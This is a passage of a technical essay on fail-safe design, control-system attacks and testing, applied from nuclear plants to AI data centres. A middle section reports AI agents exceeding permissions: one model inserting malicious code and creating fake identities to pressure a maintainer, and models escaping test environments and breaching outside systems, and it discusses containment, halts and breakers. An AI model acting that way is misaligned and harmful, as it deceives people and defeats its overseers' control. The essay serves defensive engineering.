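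| Feedwater valves close after a steam-pipe signal (Davis-Besse) | Violent cooling through a broken pipe | Loss of all feedwater |
| Diesel stops on a high-temperature signal (Vogtle) | Engine damage | Loss of power for cooling |

"Fail-safe" therefore means little unless the designer names both the failure and the hazard. A proper description of the Unit 1 valves would be "fail-safe against a pipe break when the detector loses power". A reader could then ask what happens if the detector loses power when no pipe has broken.

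The designers' choice to have the valves close on loss of power was not careless, because an earthquake can disable the battery and break a pipe at the same time. They could instead have let the valves stay where they were, since a battery failure alone is much more likely than both failures together. Their choice went wrong because Unit 1 had no other cooling that worked without electricity and because the staff did not know the valves were designed to close.

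### What designers changed

Some of the changes were modest. At its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, TEPCO has strengthened the battery supply for the steam-driven pump, arranged for staff to reset a tripped turbine on the spot, and written procedures for adjusting the steam flow by hand. Staff at such plants can also use mechanical gauges, as long as they can reach them safely. The Investigation Committee's *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* describes gauges in the reactor buildings that work without electricity. Pressure straightens a curved tube, which moves a needle.

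Newer designs rely more on gravity and natural circulation, in which hot fluid rises and cooler, denser fluid sinks. The pressure that drives the flow is

difference in density × gravity × height.

When a condenser sits ten metres above a reactor at 7 megapascals, the returning water weighs about 740 kg per cubic metre and the rising steam about 37. The driving pressure is (740 − 37) × 9.8 × 10 ≈ 69,000 pascals, or about 0.7 bar. That is enough to drive flow through a wide pipe but much less than a pump can supply, so a partly closed valve or a pocket of trapped gas can disrupt the flow.

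The AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor, has a heat exchanger in a large water tank above the core. Compressed air holds its valves shut, and they open if the air or the control power fails. Both the heat exchanger and the tank are inside the containment, so opening the valves does not send reactor water outside it. This removes the conflict between cooling the reactor and sealing the containment that disabled cooling at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, where the condensers were outside. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 before the Fukushima accident, and two now run at Vogtle.

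When the water in the tank boils, the steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment and drains back. Water from a tank on the roof runs down the outside of the steel and carries the heat away. The design needs no operator action and no mains or diesel power for 72 hours. By the decay-heat formula given earlier, the 3,400 MW (thermal) reactor would produce enough decay heat in that time to evaporate about 1,700 tonnes of water. The roof tank holds more than this, but someone has to refill it after 72 hours.

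Passive cooling systems still depend on some parts working. The AP1000 needs batteries for its instruments and for some valves that are opened by small explosive charges. Unit 1's condensers were also passive, but closed valves stopped them from working.

A third change concerns digital protection. Four trains that run the same program can all fail because of the same bug. Since the 1990s, US regulators have therefore expected applicants to analyse that possibility and, where necessary, provide a diverse backup (one that works by a different method). The AP1000 has a second actuation system, separate from its main protection computers, that can trip the reactor and start the passive cooling. Sizewell B, in England, backs up its computers with a protection system built from magnetic logic elements, and the design for Hinkley Point C includes a backup that does not use computers.

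A diverse backup protects against a bug in one system, but not against a mistake in the requirements both systems share. A second detection circuit for Unit 1, built from different parts but with the same rule for a dead battery, would have closed the same valves.

### What carries over to data centres

Every shut-off valve on a liquid-cooled rack creates a conflict like the one at Unit 1, because closing it contains a leak but also cuts off cooling to the chips. An operator can list the state each valve, fan and breaker takes when it loses power, signal or air, along with the hazard that state guards against and the hazard it worsens. On-call staff need this list as much as the designers do, because the Fukushima operators lost hours by not knowing what position their valves were in.

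Some of the repairs would work almost unchanged in data centres. A cooling valve should report its measured position to the operator, and a flow meter can confirm it. A backup generator's speed sensors and starting logic should not depend on the UPS that the generator is meant to relieve. The generator's trips need the same sorting as Vogtle's, so that overspeed always stops the engine but a single doubtful temperature sensor does not. Amazon reached a similar conclusion in 2012 when it widened the range of power quality that its switchgear would accept.

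The most expensive nuclear safety measures do not apply to data centres, because a data centre can switch its heat off. It needs only enough cooling for the seconds or minutes before the computers shut down, not 72 hours of water. It also has no radioactive material to confine.

Natural circulation could not replace the pumps of a dense rack. Coolant at 55 °C is only about 5 kg per cubic metre lighter than coolant at 45 °C. Over a height of two metres, this difference produces a driving pressure of 5 × 9.8 × 2 ≈ 100 pascals, while narrow cold plates and hoses may need about 100,000. Even under favourable assumptions, the flow would be about 3% of normal. A tank ten metres above the racks could supply the full pressure by gravity, and would need to hold 250 litres to supply a 330 kW rack for 30 seconds. But cutting the rack's power is simpler and has fewer parts that can fail.

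Operators of data centres that buy power from a neighbouring reactor also need to consider how the two sites' protection systems interact. If a large data centre suddenly disconnects, as many in Virginia did in 2024 and 2026, the plant has to send its power elsewhere or reduce it quickly. If the reactor trips, the plant must start removing decay heat just after an electrical disturbance. Forsmark lost two of its four trains in this situation. The plant's engineers therefore need to include the data centre's disconnection settings in their analysis.

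## Attacks on facility controllers and what fixed hardware prevents

An intruder who gains control of this equipment can deliberately cause failures similar to the accidental ones described so far, and can wait until a spare machine is out of service. Fixed logic alone does not prevent this, because a PLC will run whatever program is loaded onto it. The controller also needs physical barriers that keep intruders from changing its program, settings or readings.

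### How an intruder reaches the controls

Attackers commonly get into facility control networks through remote maintenance connections. Suppliers of chillers, generators and UPS units often want remote access so that they can diagnose faults without visiting, and a site's own engineers may work from an office. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by an industrial security company, describes a common arrangement in which engineers reach the control network by logging in to an intermediate computer. An attacker who steals an engineer's password or infects the engineer's computer can get in the same way.

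Some owners connect their management systems directly to the internet. In 2022 the security firm Cyble reported finding more than 20,000 installations of data-centre management software, which monitors and sometimes controls cooling and power, that were reachable from the internet. An intruder could not necessarily get into these systems, but CISA and the US Department of Energy warned the same year that intruders were getting into internet-connected UPS units, often through unchanged default passwords.

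The products themselves can have flaws. Also in 2022, the security firm Armis described three flaws in APC's widely used Smart-UPS range that could let an attacker take over a unit remotely. In 2023, Trellix reported four flaws in CyberPower's data-centre management software and five in a networked power distribution unit from Dataprobe. Attackers could have used these flaws to bypass the login and cut power to servers. The manufacturers released fixes, but facility equipment often stays in service for a decade or more, and operators are reluctant to interrupt it for an update.

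False sensor readings can mislead a controller even if nobody has broken into it. In Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* (2023), the control engineer Joe Weiss points out that sensors for temperature, pressure and flow have no authentication. The controller therefore can't check that a reading came from the sensor. If an intruder replaces the real temperature reading with a lower one, the controller may slow the pumps while the coolant is heating up.

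Suppliers can also pass on an attack unknowingly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment of three Russian intelligence officers, which alleges that they and others hid malware called Havex in legitimate updates for industrial control software between 2012 and 2014. By this and other methods they allegedly infected more than 17,000 devices, including controllers at energy companies. Prompt updating, normally good practice, spread the malware. Signing updates digitally helps only if the attacker has not reached the computers the supplier uses to prepare and sign them.

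Protection can also fail because of a message that was not meant to do harm. Weiss describes a utility whose security staff scanned its data centre's network without trouble and then scanned its substations. The second scan stopped the protective relays' real-time communication, and in each substation it affected every device at once. Like the floods of messages at Browns Ferry and Tokyo, the scan caused a common-cause failure through the devices' shared network.

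Documented attacks on a data centre's power or cooling controls are hard to find, including for 2025 and 2026. Weiss suggests, without direct evidence, that Microsoft's 2023 outage in Sydney could have been malicious, because the pumps for all five chillers failed to receive their start signal, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the failures were independent. They probably weren't independent, since one voltage dip could have stopped all five chillers if they had the same control logic. Weiss is right, though, that investigators who treat such an outage as purely mechanical may never look for an intruder.

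### Stuxnet: false readings

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The German security analyst Ralph Langner found that an early version attacked the plant's protection system, which isolated failing centrifuges and released excess pressure. The worm recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop while it operated the valves to build up pressure. The operators' screens showed normal operation. The protection program was still running, but it received the same false readings and so did not act. A later version of the worm changed the centrifuges' speed instead.

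An auditor reading that protection program would have found nothing wrong with it. The weakness was that one controller read the sensors, decided what to do, moved the valves and reported to the operators, so an intruder who controlled it could falsify everything at once. A pressure switch wired directly to a relief valve would not have depended on that controller. The processors' own thermal trips are a similar safeguard in a data centre.

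### Triton: an attack on the safety controllers

In 2017, intruders attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers to shut the plant down in an emergency, regardless of the ordinary controllers' commands. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the intruders moved through the office and control networks to the safety system and installed malware that gave them complete remote control of it. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute and has charged one of its employees, but no court has tried the case.

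Each controller had three processors running the same logic, and it took a processor out of service if that processor disagreed with the other two. This handles a random fault in one processor but gives no protection against a malicious program, because all three processors run the program and agree.

The malware had bugs, and in June 2017 it triggered an emergency shutdown. Control Global reports that staff sent the safety modules to the manufacturer, which found nothing wrong with them, and that the plant restarted with the malware still on an engineering workstation. Investigators discovered the malware only after a second shutdown in August. The intruders later returned to a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

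The fail-safe design worked, since the controllers put the plant into a safe state when they detected an internal fault. But they detected it only because the intruders had made programming mistakes. Better malware might have stayed hidden until an emergency, when the automatic shutdown would have failed. To cause damage at a time of their choosing, the intruders would also have had to create the emergency. Dragos considers this much harder because it requires detailed knowledge of the plant and any remaining mechanical protection.

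A key switch on the front of the controller could have made the attack much harder. When the switch is in the "run" position, the controller rejects changes to its program. Dragos found that the plant had left the key in the "program" position during normal operation. In Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, Schneider Electric advises using that position only while configuring the controller, and removing the key and keeping it secure.

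According to the US government's technical analysis, once the malware was in the controller's memory, it could accept commands whatever the position of the key. Turning the key after an intrusion therefore does not restore the protection. The switch was an input to the controller's software, and malicious software could ignore it. A switch that physically disconnects the memory's write circuit would protect better.

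### What each defence removes

A hardwired trip has no network address, so no message can change the temperature at which a thermostat trips a breaker. Buyers have to check that a trip is hardwired, because many modern breakers contain a small computer whose settings someone can change over a network. An intruder may also be able to close a tripped breaker again. A lockout relay prevents this with a mechanical latch that keeps the breaker open until someone resets the relay by hand.

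Setting a controller's key switch to the run position prevents remote reprogramming, provided the switch works independently of the software. The switch does not block commands that the existing program accepts, such as a new temperature target, so the program needs fixed limits on those targets.

One-way links let data out of the protection layer and nothing in. The usual device, a data diode, has a light source on the protected side, a light detector on the other side and no path back. The receiver can't signal that a message was lost, so the sender repeats every message. If 1% of messages are lost at random, sending each message three times reduces the loss to 0.01³, or one in a million.

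A diode can't sit between a supervisory controller and the cooling equipment, because the controller has to send the equipment the coolant temperatures it chooses. The diode therefore belongs between the protection layer and everything else. Dragos describes a firewall that lets other systems read safety data but not change anything. It is more flexible than a diode but relies on software, where an intruder may find a flaw. Machine-checked proofs can rule out some kinds of flaw. A separate safety network is more secure than such a firewall, but operators can't use its sensor data for ordinary control.

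Even an isolated controller needs occasional updates, and technicians bring them on laptops and memory sticks. Investigators generally believe that Stuxnet entered Natanz this way. The FBI therefore recommends scanning such media before use and never connecting a safety system's engineering workstation to any other network.

Independent sensors protect against one false reading. If two sensors correctly read 54 °C and 55 °C while an intruder makes a third read 30 °C, a controller that uses the middle value acts on 54 °C. But if all three readings pass through the same network gateway, an intruder there can change them together.

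Sensor readings are harder to falsify when the controller checks them against measurements of other quantities. Coolant flowing at 500 litres a minute through a 330 kW rack should warm by about 10 K. If the temperature sensors show a rise of only 3 K while separate meters confirm the power and the flow, at least one reading is wrong. Replayed temperature readings would also stop matching the power meter when the training job's load changed. Designers still have to decide what the controller does when readings disagree. If it trips the rack, one false reading can cause an outage, but if it only raises an alarm, a real fault may keep heating the chips.

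### Insiders, altered settings and provoked trips

Someone with access to the equipment can defeat all of these defences. A technician can turn the key, bridge a thermostat's contacts with a short wire or raise its setting with a screwdriver. The FBI's advice is mostly about making such tampering difficult and noticeable. The FBI recommends locked cabinets, regular checks on who holds the keys, and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a safety controller is in program mode.

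An altered set point may do more harm than a deleted trip because it is harder to notice. If someone raises a coolant trip from 60 °C to 80 °C, it still passes a test that checks only whether it opens the breaker. To catch the change, staff have to compare the setting with a record that an intruder can't edit, such as a signed sheet in the cabinet, and test that the trip operates at 60 °C.

An attacker may also want to trigger the protection. Dragos regards a plant shutdown as the most likely and easiest result of an attack on a safety system. An intruder can force the system into its safe state when nothing is wrong, or just make a noticeable change that leaves staff unsure whether they can trust the system. Dragos expects the investigation to make the shutdown much longer.

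Hardwired protection can't prevent an intruder from forcing a shutdown, because a thermostat doesn't detect why the coolant is hot. An intruder who controls the pumps can slow them until the coolant overheats and the thermostat trips, which protects the chips but stops the computation. Fixed minimum pump speeds make this attack harder, and separate trips for each rack limit how much one false signal can stop. Two-out-of-three voting between sensors also helps, because an intruder has to falsify two sensors to provoke a trip, though falsifying two is also enough to prevent one.

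### The hosted AI system as a source of commands

In an AI data centre, unauthorised commands could also come from the model running on its racks. NVIDIA (2026) explains that liquid cooling connects the computer systems and the building systems, which operators have historically run separately. One link is the leak notice that makes the building management system isolate a rack.

An AI agent or a human intruder with control of the cluster software could presumably send a false leak notice and shut down healthy racks. NVIDIA says such integrations must preserve both sides' security boundaries, and its setup guide recommends a firewall and encryption for the customer-provided message server. Encryption would not stop a false notice from the genuine sender. The building management system could limit the harm by shutting down only one rack in response to a network notice, and waiting for its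 own leak sensors or a person to confirm the leak before shutting down more.

Good evidence shows that AI agents sometimes exceed their permissions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

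AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the model had not broken out of its test environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, and some runs had a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible by permitted means. The agents targeted people and services online, not industrial equipment. The incident is therefore evidence that an agent may misuse access it already has, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

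Anthropic attributes its models' behaviour in such incidents partly to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm while narrowly pursuing a task. It also found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. An agent with access to a building's controls might likewise treat a live breaker as simulated, so a written warning on the interface would be a weak safeguard.

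Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through a software flaw and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then reduced its research systems' internet connections but kept some for measurements, logging and authentication. It had its own AI agents test these connections, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every one. In September another model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its restrictions.

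OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing alone is not enough to contain highly capable models. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors them, and keeps teams of its strongest models trying to break the containment. None of these incidents involved power or cooling controls, but they matter here because a building's controls also need connections for measurements and logs. A data diode could send both out without giving the model a way in, but it would not work for authentication, which needs replies.

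An agent that keeps trying is more likely to get past a software barrier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that models that work on a task for a long time have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If each attempt to get past a barrier had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Repeated attempts don't help if no wire connects the agent to the safety controller. But an agent might persuade a person to turn the key that unlocks the controller, as Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer to accept its code. Staff should therefore confirm any unlock request in person or by calling a number they already know.

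### Stopping a model with software or with a breaker

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a software halt for its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job has an identifier, and that the software running the model checks whether the job may continue before producing more output. The delay arises because the system caches recent permissions to handle the number of requests.

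Control Room is fixed control in the same sense as for cooling and power. Another model may raise the alarm, but the halt follows a written rule and does not depend on the job to carry it out. Control Room is also fail-safe, because all the jobs that depend on it stop if it fails. As with a fail-safe trip, the drawback is that an attacker who disables Control Room can stop all of those jobs at once.

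| | Control Room | Opening the rack's breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Time after the order | Up to 35 s | Usually under 0.1 s, plus the time any stored energy in the rack lasts |
| What stops | Model output for one job | Everything on the rack |
| What it relies on | Every copy of the model-running software making the check | Every power feed having a breaker that staff can open |
| If the stop mechanism fails | Output stops | A breaker that needs a trip signal stays closed |
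| What may continue | Programs the model has already started | Copies of the model on other racks or sites |

Deciding to stop a run can take far longer than stopping it. In OpenAI's September incident, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The run did not stop automatically as expected, staff were unsure whether it should have, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. A 35-second halt would be less than half a percent of that delay, and a breaker would not have helped until someone decided to open it. Operators therefore need a written rule for who may order a stop and on what evidence.

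At a site with UPS units and generators, the computers keep running after staff open the main grid breaker, because the batteries take over and the generators start. To stop the computers, staff have to disconnect them downstream of every backup source. In NVIDIA's design, that means opening all four of a rack's feeds. At a site like Microsoft's in Atlanta, where the GPUs have no UPS or generators, opening the grid breaker would be enough.

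Opening a breaker also stops everyone else's work on the same circuit. If a training job on all 110,592 GPUs of NVIDIA's example site saves its progress every 30 minutes, a power cut would destroy 15 minutes of work on average, or about 27,600 GPU-hours. Control Room can stop one job and leave others running on the same machines, so it is usually the better first step.

A breaker doesn't depend on software that may have failed or come under someone else's control. Diario TI reports that OpenAI continually searches for model-running software started, by accident or on purpose, without the Control Room check. A halt order wouldn't stop such software, but cutting its power would. An operator could therefore order the software halt first, then use a separate power meter to check that the load falls. If a hall that runs only the halted job still draws high power after a minute, staff can open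 its breakers with a hardwired switch, and lockout relays will keep them open. The meter is less useful in a hall that several jobs share, because the other jobs keep the load high.

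## How fixed control layers are tested and verified

A protective trip may go unused for years, and a fault that develops in that time often gives no sign, so engineers can't rely on normal operation to show that the trip works. For example, a function that stops a rack when it loses coolant flow goes through the usual stages of hazard analysis, a written requirement, design and checking of the logic, a factory test, a test of the whole site, and further tests for as long as the rack is in use.

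### From a hazard to a requirement

Engineers begin the hazard analysis by listing what can go wrong. A rack can lose coolant flow because a pump fails, a valve closes, a filter clogs, a hose comes off or a controller sets the pump speed to zero. Stein and Gill want data-centre controls to respond to the failure or degradation of any device, including sensors, drives, electrical circuits and communication paths.

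*Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) explains that the older practice was to find everything that could go dangerously wrong and fix it. Nobody can be sure of having found everything. IEC 61508 introduced the approach of estimating the risk and reducing it until it is acceptable.

An estimate for the flow trip might use the following invented rates. Each of the 1,536 racks at NVIDIA's example site loses its flow once in ten years, or about 154 losses a year across the site. The processors' own thermal trips prevent damage in 99% of cases, leaving about 1.54 dangerous cases a year. An operator who will accept one damaged rack in 100 years therefore needs a flow trip that fails in no more than about 0.65% of cases (0.01 / 1.54). This estimate assumes the two kinds of trip fail independently and ignores parts such as memory that may have no thermal trip.

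"Stop the rack if flow is lost" is too vague to test. A usable requirement for a 330 kW rack, which normally receives 500 litres a minute, could read:

- If the flow stays below 250 litres a minute for one second, remove all power from the rack within another half second.
- Treat a broken sensor wire as low flow.
- Keep the power off until a person resets the trip at the rack.

### How often the trip may fail

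A flow switch can stick and a relay's contacts can weld together. If such failures occur at a rate λ and staff test the trip at intervals of T hours, the chance that it has already failed is about λt when t hours have passed since the last test. It rises from zero to λT, so the average probability of failure on demand is about λT / 2. With two undetected dangerous failures per million hours and a yearly test, this is

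0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088.

On IEC 61508's scale, where SIL 1 runs from 0.1 down to 0.01 and each higher level is ten times stricter, the single channel falls near the weaker end of SIL 2 but misses the operator's target of 0.0065. Testing it every six months would halve the figure to 0.0044 and meet the target. To qualify for SIL 2, the channel must also meet the standard's requirements for design and the development process.

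The other remedy is a second channel, with its own switch and wiring, that can also stop the rack. Suppose 10% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as dirt in the coolant that jams both switches. The shared part contributes 0.1 × λT / 2, as if it were a single channel. For the rest, both channels must have failed separately, and the average of (0.9λt)² over the interval is (0.9λT)² / 3. The total is

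0.00088 + 0.00008 ≈ 0.00096,

which is just inside SIL 3. Shared causes account for nine tenths of it. Without them the pair would reach about 0.0001, so a third identical switch would help much less than replacing one of the two with a different kind of device. A sensor that measures the pressure drop across the rack, for example, is unlikely to jam in the same way.

### Voting

When either of two channels can trip the rack on its own, a false signal from either one also trips it. The table compares four arrangements, assuming that each channel gives five false signals per million hours, that staff repair the channel within a day, and that a tenth of these false signals affect every channel at once.

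| Arrangement | Chance of a missed trip | Band | Spurious trips a year, 1,536 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | SIL 2 | 67 |
| Two channels, either can trip | 0.00096 | SIL 3 | 128 |
| Two channels, both must agree | 0.017 | SIL 1 | 7 |
| Three channels, any two can trip | 0.0011 | SIL 2 | 7 |

Three channels can form three different pairs, so independent failures contribute three times as much as in the two-channel design, and two-out-of-three voting narrowly misses SIL 3. The three-channel design still meets the operator's target by a wide margin and causes one nineteenth as many spurious trips as the two-channel design. Almost all of the remaining spurious trips come from shared causes.

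The table assumes that each channel is complete, from the flow switch to the device that removes the power, but engineers often triple the sensors and keep only one set of breakers. In NVIDIA's design, all four of a rack's feed breakers must open. If each has 0.5 dangerous failures per million hours, together they add another 0.0088, nearly eight times as much as the three voted channels. A second way to remove the power, such as switching off the output of the rack's power shelves, would therefore improve the trip more than any change to its sensors.

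Voting between computers does not remove a bug that they all share, and having separate teams write their own versions of the program helps less than one might expect. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if failures were independent. The paper also shows how much the reliability of voting depends on independence. If each of three programs fails once in a million runs and runs once a second, a two-out-of-three vote fails about once in 100 million hours when failures are independent. Without that assumption, the chance of failure in a single hour could be as high as about 1%.

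### Checking every case

The logic that combines these signals may run in a PLC. A program with 20 on-off inputs has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 input combinations. At 10 milliseconds each, a test computer could try them all in about three hours. But a program that stores values from earlier inputs can respond differently to the same inputs. Twenty on-off values in memory raise the number of cases to about a trillion, which would take roughly 350 years to test. A one-second timer that counts in steps of 10 milliseconds multiplies the number of cases by a further hundred.

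Model checking uses a program called a model checker, which takes a mathematical description of the PLC program and a property that should always hold, and computes which states the PLC program can reach. It doesn't have to try the cases one by one, because it can handle large groups of states together and ignore inputs that don't affect the property. If the property can fail, the checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that leads to the failure.

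A three-line version of the flow trip shows what this can catch:

1. If the flow has been low for one second, set the trip.
2. If someone is pressing the reset button, clear the trip.
3. Allow power only if the trip is clear.

If the reset button is stuck, line 2 clears the trip in every cycle and the rack keeps running without coolant. A tester who stops the flow, sees the power go off and then presses reset will miss this fault. A model checker given the property "if the flow has been low for one second, the power is off" would return this case as a counterexample. Swapping the first two lines removes the fault.

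CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has used model checking alongside ordinary tests on its PLC programs for over a decade. A flaw in one of these programs could damage an accelerator or endanger people, according to *Application of formal methods to critical control systems at CERN*. CERN's tool, PLCverif, translates the PLC's source code and the requirement into the input language of existing model checkers, as the Fault Tolerant Systems Research Group's *Application of Formal Methods to Verify Industrial Control Code (Theta4PLCverif)* describes. Engineers can enter a requirement by filling in the blanks of a standard sentence, so they don't need to learn the underlying logic notation.

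CERN engineers checked a fail-safe program of about 2,000 lines, whose 240 on-off inputs have about 10⁷² combinations. They wrote about 30 properties that the program had to satisfy, and checking each took a minute or two on average. They found bugs in the code and mistakes in the specification. CERN has found such problems even in well-tested systems that were already in service. Its engineers also warn that the method takes considerable effort, much of it spent stating the requirements precisely.

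A successful check applies only to the model, so it does not cover a stuck flow switch, and it assumes that the manufacturer's compiler translates the source code correctly. Some PLC programs also contain blocks whose code the supplier keeps secret. *Formal Verification as a Service* (2025), which describes CERN's work on a safety system at the GSI accelerator centre in Germany, explains that checkers must know exactly how these blocks behave before verifying the whole program. The two laboratories also separated the people who wrote the requirements from those who checked the program, following IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard. A programmer who has misread a requirement would probably misread it again when checking the result.

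### Factory and site tests

At the factory, engineers connect the finished control cabinet to a simulator that imitates the switches and breakers. They can create faults that would be expensive to create on a live rack, such as cutting each sensor wire in turn, removing a power supply or holding the reset button down. They should also flood the network port with messages, because the PLCs in Tokyo apparently froze under such a flood. For the flow trip, they measure the time from the loss of the signal to the command that opens the breakers.

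During commissioning, technicians install the real switches on site and close a real valve to test the trip. They can keep the rack at low power so that the chips stay cool if the trip fails. Stein and Gill list commissioning among the five areas that decide whether data-centre controls are reliable.

Technicians then test the whole site by opening the breaker that connects it to the grid while the racks, or heaters that stand in for them, draw full load. This can reveal conflicts between parts that each passed their own tests. Suppose a short voltage dip stops the coolant pumps but not the computers. Vertiv's unit takes about 2.7 seconds to regain its speed, but the flow trip acts after only one second, so every rack would shut down after a dip that the site should have survived. The model checker and the factory test could not reveal this conflict, because the program does exactly what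 the requirement specifies.

The operator could put the pumps on a UPS, or lengthen the delay to three seconds and rely on the processors to throttle in the meantime. After either change, the operator would have to repeat some of the earlier checks.

Cleanly disconnecting the utility supply is an easy test in some respects, because it would not reproduce the long voltage sag or the hot return water behind the two Sydney outages. A good site test includes sags and repeated dips, and keeps the heat load running until the chillers have restarted. Even this does not rule out failure. Amazon had tested its entire Virginia data centre seven weeks before the 2012 storm in which the generators failed to provide a stable voltage.

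### Proof tests

A proof test is a periodic check for failures that would otherwise stay hidden. The formula λT / 2 assumes that the test finds every such failure and that staff then fully repair the equipment. If a technician bridges the flow switch's contacts with a wire and the breakers open, the test has shown that the wiring and breakers work, but not that the switch responds to flow.

Suppose this shortcut finds 80% of dangerous failures, and the rest stay hidden until staff replace the equipment after ten years. The single channel's probability of failure on demand becomes

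0.8 × 0.0088 + 0.2 × 0.088 ≈ 0.025.

The channel drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1, although the records show a passed test every year.

Testing can also introduce failures. Technicians often bypass a trip while they work on it. If they forget to remove the bypass after one test in 50, and nobody notices for a month, the yearly average rises by 1/50 × 1/12 ≈ 0.0017, more than the figure for the voted channels. The controller can prevent this by cancelling the bypass after an hour. A technician who sets all three switches wrongly on the same afternoon creates a common-cause failure, so operators often test redundant channels on different dates with different staff.

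At the example site, testing each rack once a year means testing about four a day. The operator can also use the results to check the assumed failure rate. Three channels on each of 1,536 racks accumulate 40 million hours a year, so at two failures per million hours the tests should find about 81 failures. If they find 160, the true rate is roughly double, and the operator has to test more often or replace the switches.

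### What testing cannot show

This kind of measurement works well for hardware, which fails often enough to count. It works badly for rare software faults. If a program fails at a constant rate r, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than r, testers need this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

t ≈ 3 / r.

Showing by testing that a control program fails no more than once in a million hours takes 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years. For one failure in 100 million hours, it takes 34,000 years. Running the same program on all 1,536 racks at once would shorten the 34,000 years to about 22, but any change to the program restarts the count.

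Fixing bugs as they appear does not make it practical to demonstrate very high reliability by testing. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. They extended the trend to a target typical of flight control, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

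A rarely used trip is easier to test, because testers can create emergencies much faster than they occur. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to reach the same target, if each test took a tenth of a second. They consider this optimistic, since slow systems usually take longer to test and someone has to judge whether each answer was right. The flow trip's program would have to handle 3,000 emergencies without failing to support a failure probability of 0.001 per emergency. A real site would never see close to that many, but a simulator running one a minute could complete them in 50 hours.

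Results from simulated emergencies are valid only if the simulations resemble real emergencies. Learned controllers can be tested the same way, with the same weakness, so proof matters for both.

### What can be proved about a neural network

Verifying a neural network means choosing a set of inputs, such as every coolant temperature from 45 to 50 °C, and proving that none of them leads to a forbidden output. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that this problem is NP-hard. In the worst case, the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network. Most tools therefore calculate outer limits on what each layer can produce.

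These limits can be too wide. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The true output is always 0, but a tool that tracks each neuron's range separately can only place it between −1 and 1. Splitting the input range at 0.5 halves the error, and better tools also track how the neurons depend on each other. Dividing each input's range into 20 parts gives 3.2 million combinations to check with five inputs, and about 10²⁶ with 20 inputs. Practical tools split only where necessary, but the number of inputs remains a serious obstacle.

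An annual competition measures progress in verifying neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same largest network. Between the two years, the number of ranked tools rose from 7 to 13, and the main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24.

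The contestants and other researchers propose the problems and choose properties that a tool might settle within minutes, so the 94% success rate does not mean that tools can verify 94% of real networks. The properties of the largest network concern small changes to individual photographs, sometimes to a single pixel. A proof that these changes do not alter one photograph's label does not apply to any other photograph.

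Proofs about controllers cover wider conditions but much smaller networks:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | The drone settles back to its target state |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The system stays safe from any certified starting state |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Correct turn advice in stated situations |
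| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Predicted power flows stay close to the grid's limits |

A learned controller that reads half a dozen sensors on a CDU could be small enough for such methods, but its proof would also need a model of the pumps and pipes. In the drone problem, the model of the drone is itself a neural network trained to approximate the real dynamics, so a proof applies to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation holds.

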